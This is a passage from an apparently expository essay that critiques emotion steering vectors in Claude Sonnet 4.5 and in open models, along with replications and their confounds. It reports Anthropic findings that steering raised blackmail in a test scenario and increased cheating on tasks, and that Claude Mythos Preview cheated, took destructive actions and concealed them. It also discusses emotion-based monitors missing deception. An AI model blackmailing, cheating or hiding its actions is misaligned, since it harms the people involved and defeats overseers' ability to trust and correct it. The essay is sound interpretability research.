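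To estimate how many ineffective directions there are, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, nearly all the variation lay in about 60 directions. But a direction in which activations vary little may still affect the output strongly if a researcher adds a vector along it. And if each prompt supplied one activation, 200 prompts could show variation in at most 199 directions in any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the ones that don't affect the output.

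They also tested the claim directly. For five traits, such as formality and politeness, they compared steering with $v$ to steering with $v$ plus a random vector at right angles to it. Classifier ratings of the outputs differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. The differences would also be small if steering did little, because both outputs were steered. In one case, two vectors for sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but had similar effects, probably because neither changed the classifier's rating much.

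The logit measurements count against the claim. When the added vector was as long as $v$, it moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as $v$ did. So the outputs were clearly distinguishable, even if a formality classifier rated them alike.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector to $v$ changed the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector did. The ratio of the two changes was between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen, close to the $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ expected if every direction affected the output equally. Replacing $v$ with a random vector at right angles to it moves the activation by $\sqrt{2}$ if both have length 1, while adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 moves it by 1. The ratios in Llama were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, mostly because $v$ moved Llama's logits more than a random vector did.

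There is better support for a weaker version of the claim, that quite different vectors can do equally well on a particular test. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors that make a model treat a code name such as "City 12345" as London. Vectors from different training runs had low cosine similarity with one another, and very low cosine similarity with the difference between the average activations for London and for the code name. This simple difference vector also worked well in early layers.

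The examples completely determine the difference of means, so the uncertainty is in how to interpret good steering. Good steering shows that *some* component of the vector produces the behaviour. As in the experiment with letters, that component can be a small part of the vector and can differ from the concept the vector is named after.

More tests of the same kind would add little, since vectors that give similar results on one test will usually do so on similar tests. Researchers learn more from tests where the competing explanations predict different results, such as a test with a new assignment of letters.

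### What each test can rule out

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection on new examples of the same kind | A vector that consists only of chance differences | Any confound that the new examples share |
| Comparison with a word-count classifier | Success that depends on wording alone, if the vector does much better | Confounds that need knowledge to detect, such as whether a city and a country match |
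| Shuffled labels | A difference between the groups that chance could produce | Systematic differences |
| Detection where the concept and a known confound conflict | Reliance on that confound | Other confounds |
| Random vectors of the same length | An effect that any disturbance of that size would have | Which part of the vector produces the effect |
| Effects on individual prompts, split by answer | A good average that hides opposite effects | Groups that nobody thought to compare |
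| Cross-Rule Transfer | A general push towards one answer | Narrower shortcuts, and any task the model doesn't already do well |
| New answer letters, symbols and row order | An effect that follows the letter, symbol or row | Whether the model's own writing changes |
| Open-ended answers | An effect limited to multiple choice | Side effects, and other attributes that produce the same behaviour |
| Related behaviour, including under jailbreaks | Damage to the behaviour tested | Damage to anything else |

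## Emotion vectors in Claude and in open models

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic used averaged activations to argue, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, that the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model represents emotions internally and that these representations change what it does. Adding a "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario, and adding a "calm" vector made it less likely. They call such patterns functional emotions and stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything. Their claim depends on whether the "desperate" vector represents desperation.

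### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of emotion and topic, 205,200 in all. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

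The researchers ran the model on each story and averaged its activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. Most of their results use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

This fully crossed design handles several confounds well. The topics are exactly balanced, and the story form and Claude's general style cancel. Chance differences should also be small. In the earlier example, ten texts per group gave a cosine of 0.33 with the true shift; 1,200 stories would give about 0.98.

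Anything that Claude writes more often for one emotion than for the others remains in that emotion's vector. For example, someone wipes their palms on their jeans in two of the five "nervous" stories that the paper prints and in one of the five "desperate" stories. A jaw goes slack in two of the five "surprised" stories.

The characters' circumstances can also vary with the emotion, even though the topics don't. One topic was finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In the "desperate" version, a man finds the ring when he has to sell his belongings because his rent cheque has bounced. A calm version would probably give him a different reason for being there. If desperate characters have more money trouble than the others, the "desperate" vector partly represents money trouble. One of the five output tokens that this vector promotes most is "bankrupt".

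Subtracting the mean of two vectors from each makes them opposites, whatever the model represents. With 171 unrelated emotions, subtracting the mean would hardly change the cosines, but the list contains many near-synonyms and may behave more like two classes, pleasant and unpleasant. The negative cosine between joy and sadness is therefore weak evidence that Claude represents them as opposites.

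### The projection onto neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues found that attributes unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the model's activation along the vectors. To reduce this, they computed the principal components of the model's activations on neutral conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They then removed enough of the leading components from every emotion vector to account for 50% of the variance in those activations.

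The neutral conversations cover programming, factual questions, office work and practical advice. The leading components of their activations probably distinguish, for example, code from prose or questions from answers. Removing these components stops the vectors from responding to such differences, which helps researchers read the scores token by token.

The projection is unlikely to remove the directions for sweaty palms or bounced cheques. Emotionless conversations about code rarely mention either, so those directions account for little of the variance. The prompt for the conversations even banned pleasantries such as "Great question!". The projection therefore mainly removes attributes that vary in ordinary conversation, and leaves those that occur mostly in emotional stories. Neutral stories with bodily sensations, such as one about someone jogging on a hot day, would be better for finding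 the direction for a racing heart.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that the projection reduced some of the fluctuation from token to token, but that the qualitative findings also hold for the raw vectors, so the findings don't depend on the 50% threshold. Both versions could still contain the same confounds, and they write that the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds".

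### Anthropic's checks

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on a large collection of other documents and report that each was strongly active on text that illustrated its emotion. They also listed the output tokens that each vector promotes. The "sad" vector promoted "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" vector promoted "desperate" and "urgent". The "desperate" stories weren't allowed to contain that word, so the model must have connected it with what happens in them.

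The researchers also checked the vectors on 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning. The vectors generally matched the intended emotions. The "loving" vector was active for all 12, which the researchers attribute to Claude preparing a sympathetic reply.

To rule out a response to particular words, the researchers changed only a number in the prompt. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. Since the rest of the prompt was identical, the vector can't have been responding to frightening words. But a vector for danger would react in the same way, so this test doesn't distinguish terror from danger.

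The researchers also checked the vectors against Claude's preferences. They asked Claude to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity correlated with the activity's score at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

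They then added vectors to the activations for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised their scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, then on the usual Elo scale it would now choose that activity 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, a vector's effect on the scores had a correlation of 0.85 with how well it had predicted preferences.

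This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices, but not that each of the 35 emotions has its own effect. Suppose every vector contains some general pleasantness or unpleasantness, and only this component affects preferences. Vectors with more pleasantness would then predict preferences better and raise the scores more, which would produce the same correlation. Removing the common component from all the vectors and steering with what remains would test this directly.

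Vectors from a second dataset help to rule out some conventions of fiction as confounds. A model wrote dialogues between a person and an AI assistant on the same topics as the stories, with an emotion assigned to each speaker. The researchers made vectors for the current speaker's emotion and compared them with the story vectors on the same test texts. The activations of the two sets agreed fairly well, with an average $r^2$ of 0.66. Dialogues with an AI rarely describe physical signs of emotion such as sweaty palms or slack jaws, so the story vectors can't represent only those signs. But about a third of the variation wasn't shared, and both datasets could contain the same typical circumstances for each emotion.

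A failed experiment in the same paper shows the value of also testing on ordinary documents. The researchers trained a classifier to detect a character's lasting emotional state, even when the character hides it. Its accuracy on five kinds of held-out examples ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest activation had little emotional content. The researchers suggest that the classifier had learned quirks of its training data, and they didn't rely on it.

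### The map of emotions in other models

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the published method to the base model Gemma 2 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote 205,200 stories, because Anthropic hadn't released the originals. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

In both models, the 171 vectors differ most along an axis that runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which psychologists call valence. A second axis roughly follows arousal, from quiet to agitated. In Gemma, the two axes accounted for 27% and 13% of the variance, almost the same as in Claude. The valence axis was stable, but the arousal axis appeared clearly only in the later layers and with the full list of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated.

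The neutral projection again made little difference to these results. It removed 18% of the variance in Gemma's vectors, but the correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.68 to 0.72 for valence and from 0.62 to 0.67 for arousal.

Hollowell also made emotion vectors from Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had processed the stories. These vectors depend only on which tokens the stories contain, since embeddings carry no information about order or context. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at the layer used for the main results. The main axis correlated with valence at 0.48.

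Much of the orderly map of emotions therefore comes from Claude using different words for different emotions. Arousal is an exception. Its correlation in the embeddings is only 0.18, so most of it seems to form in later layers. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected a simple embedding model to show a similar map, and treated their own as a sanity check.

### Changing who writes the stories

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote a set of stories and then read both sets, so the effect of the writer can be separated from the effect of the reader. The table shows how well the first two axes matched human ratings of valence and arousal:

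| Reader | Writer | Stories per emotion | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 9 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 9 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Valence appears in every combination. Arousal is much clearer when Gemma-4-E4B wrote the stories, whichever model reads them, so the difference must come from the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal. If so, the arousal axis might partly represent those physical signs. A higher correlation with human ratings doesn't show whether Gemma's stories convey arousal better or just mention its physical signs more often.

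The size of these effects is uncertain because the study used only nine stories per emotion. With that few, the vector in the earlier example would have a cosine of only 0.42 with the true shift. Nine stories also can't cover 100 topics, so topic differences no longer cancel.

The last four rows of the table also show the best result among 31 or 40 layers, while the first two come from a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. At that depth, the valence correlations were 0.69 and 0.57 in Apertus-8B but only 0.02 and 0.10 in Gemma-4-E4B. The pattern of similarities between Gemma's emotion vectors changed much less across layers, so other axes may still have carried information about valence.

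The study compares each set of vectors with human ratings. To measure the writer's influence more directly, one could have the same model read different writers' stories and take the cosine between the resulting vectors for the same emotion. Hollowell cites a study by Maheswaran and Desarkar in which emotion vectors from different datasets were nearly interchangeable, so the writer may matter less for some purposes than the arousal results suggest.

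### A replication with the sign reversed

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated Anthropic's checks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with another 205,200 stories. The intended emotion had the highest score among 12 candidates for 9 of the 12 implied-emotion messages. About three matches would be expected by chance if the vectors separated only pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and about five if they also separated high from low arousal. The result suggests that the vectors contain something more specific than pleasantness and arousal. When only a number in the prompt changed, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction.

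Hong's steering result was the opposite of Anthropic's. Adding vectors that predicted a preference for an activity lowered the activity's score, with a correlation of −0.96 across 35 vectors. The "content" vector, for example, lowered the average score by 4.6 points. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, which supposedly makes it reject unsafe activities more strongly when steered with positive emotions.

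The effects are too small to support much interpretation. A change of five Elo points turns an even choice into a 51% preference. Anthropic's vectors changed scores by hundreds of points. Hong's scores covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Anthropic's, which explains only a little of the difference. Hong also steered at a single layer, while Anthropic steered at several.

The high correlation doesn't make the reversal much more convincing, because if the 35 vectors differ mainly in valence, one slight effect of valence would put all 35 points on a line. The result does show that a vector that predicts preferences well can steer them in the opposite direction.

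### What activates the vectors in ordinary text

Hollowell ran Gemma's vectors over 47,274 documents from the same four kinds of source Anthropic used. While choosing passages for a figure, Hollowell noticed that most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. The activations peaked on words like "don't" and "couldn't", and on citations and figure labels. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both emotions.

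To measure this more systematically, Hollowell classified the token with the highest activation for each vector. A peak counted as structural if it fell on a bare number, punctuation, a space or a function word such as "the". Peaks were structural for 51.5% of the emotion vectors, compared with 66.0% of 200 random directions. Structural peaks are therefore partly a general feature of extreme scores.

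The vectors are not independent, so the comparison with random directions is less certain than the number of vectors suggests. If they were independent, the difference of 14.5 percentage points would be almost three standard errors. But eight of the ten vectors related to joy peaked on the same token in the same document. The top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors gave 320 peaks, but only 72 of them were distinct. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages.

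Random directions are also a weak control. Hollowell could build vectors from the same stories grouped by topic or by first-person narration instead of emotion. If these vectors also peaked on structural tokens about half the time, the emotion vectors' advantage over random directions would have little to do with emotion.

A structural peak can occur in a passage that expresses the right emotion. The largest category of structural peaks was the digit in placeholders such as "NAME_1", which replace people's names in a collection of chats. One passage contained "NAME_1 was overjoyed", so it expressed joy even though the vector peaked on the person's name. Earlier research found that models partly summarise sentiment at names and punctuation. However, Hollowell didn't judge whether the content words were relevant, so the 51.5% doesn't include peaks on unrelated content words.

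The fear-related vectors seem to represent something much less specific than 16 different emotions. Hollowell describes them as acting like a single "racing-heart detector" at their highest activations. One would expect this if Claude had conveyed many kinds of fear through the same physical sensations, although actual fear also makes people's hearts race.

Hollowell concludes that the vectors reliably find emotional passages, even though their peaks often land on the wrong token. The evidence that they find the passages reliably is limited. Every vector scored its own stories higher than ordinary text, by a median of 2.1 standard deviations, but those stories were used to build it. The paper doesn't count how many of the top passages express the right emotion. Gemma also failed the test with 12 implied emotions, because the intended emotion never had the highest raw score among the 171.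 After seeing this failure, Hollowell added a correction for each vector's typical score. The intended emotion was then always among the top 15, but Hollowell doesn't treat the improved result as a finding.

The cosine between two emotion vectors predicted how much their activations rose and fell together over 831,703 tokens, with a correlation of 0.91. This result is also weaker evidence about emotion than it looks, because two vectors that point in similar directions tend to give similar scores on any text. Vectors for types of furniture would probably show much the same pattern.

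These results show that emotion vectors can form an orderly map even when some of them also respond to unrelated text, such as engine patents. They come from a different model that hasn't been trained as an assistant, so Claude's "desperate" vector may not have the same problem.

### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may represent kinds of situations rather than emotions. For example, the "desperate" vector might track being under pressure with few options left. People often describe such situations in emotional language, so a model that learns from human text will associate the two. Adding the vector could then encourage extreme measures by making the model treat its options as nearly exhausted, without involving any representation of desperation.

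Much of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one analysis, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model failed at a task and less active when it found a shortcut, even if the shortcut was cheating. In another, vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them. A "perfectionist" vector, which represents a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris thinks both vectors may have made the model treat its situation as risky.

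Peiris also points out that adding the "desperate" vector to Sonnet 4.5 made it cheat more on tasks without sounding desperate, whereas subtracting the "calm" vector made it cheat more and sound agitated. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the text should have shown it.

These observations fit the situational reading, but they don't rule out the emotional one. Desperation and paranoia can affect people differently too, and a desperate person may act calmly. Peiris finds it odd that the "satisfied" vector became active when the model presented an incorrect proof, but people can also be satisfied with a wrong proof.

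Part of the disagreement is about what an emotion concept includes. Sofroniew and colleagues say that each of their vectors represents a broad concept covering both expressions of an emotion and situations likely to provoke it. By that definition, it isn't a mistake for a desperation vector to respond to a typical cause of desperation, but it is a problem if someone uses the vector to tell whether the model is acting *as if* desperate or merely reading about someone with no money.

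Two of Anthropic's experiments partly separate an emotion from its usual situation. In the first, a text said that two people felt different emotions, with little other context. When the text later referred to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became more active again. In the second, the Tylenol prompt, the user feels great but the dose is dangerous. The vectors thus respond to a stated emotion without its usual circumstances and to dangerous circumstances without a frightened speaker. The second response could reflect the assistant's alarm rather than the danger itself, but the vectors seem most likely to represent a mixture of emotion and situation.

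The emotion vectors probably mix general valence and arousal with other things. In Gemma 2 27B, the first two axes account for only 40% of the variance among the vectors. The rest could come from distinctions between emotions, from the circumstances in which they typically occur, and from habits of storytelling. In Claude, valence alone could explain the preference results, but not why the implied-emotion messages mostly activated the right vectors.

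Peiris mainly proposes running the emotion vectors on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions, because Anthropic reported other measurements for those episodes but not this one. If the vectors were inactive, a monitor based on emotions would miss some deception. But this wouldn't show what the vectors represent when they are active, since emotions might play no part in concealment. A second proposal is to check whether features associated with cheating become active before or after the "desperate" vector. If they always came first, that would count against desperation as the initial cause.

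Comparing steering with the "angry" and "afraid" vectors would separate the readings more directly. Both emotions are unpleasant and agitated, so if only valence and arousal mattered, versions of the vectors matched on those two dimensions should have similar effects. If one made the model confrontational and the other made it cautious, the vectors would have to contain something more specific.

To separate emotions from situations, researchers could write pairs of stories with the same opening, such as a bounced rent cheque, and change only whether the character panics or shrugs. The average difference in activations between the two versions would exclude the money trouble, because it is the same in both. If this difference vector had a high cosine similarity with the original "desperate" vector and also made blackmail more likely, that would strongly support the emotional reading. If both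 characters instead scored about equally high on the original vector, it would mostly represent their situation.
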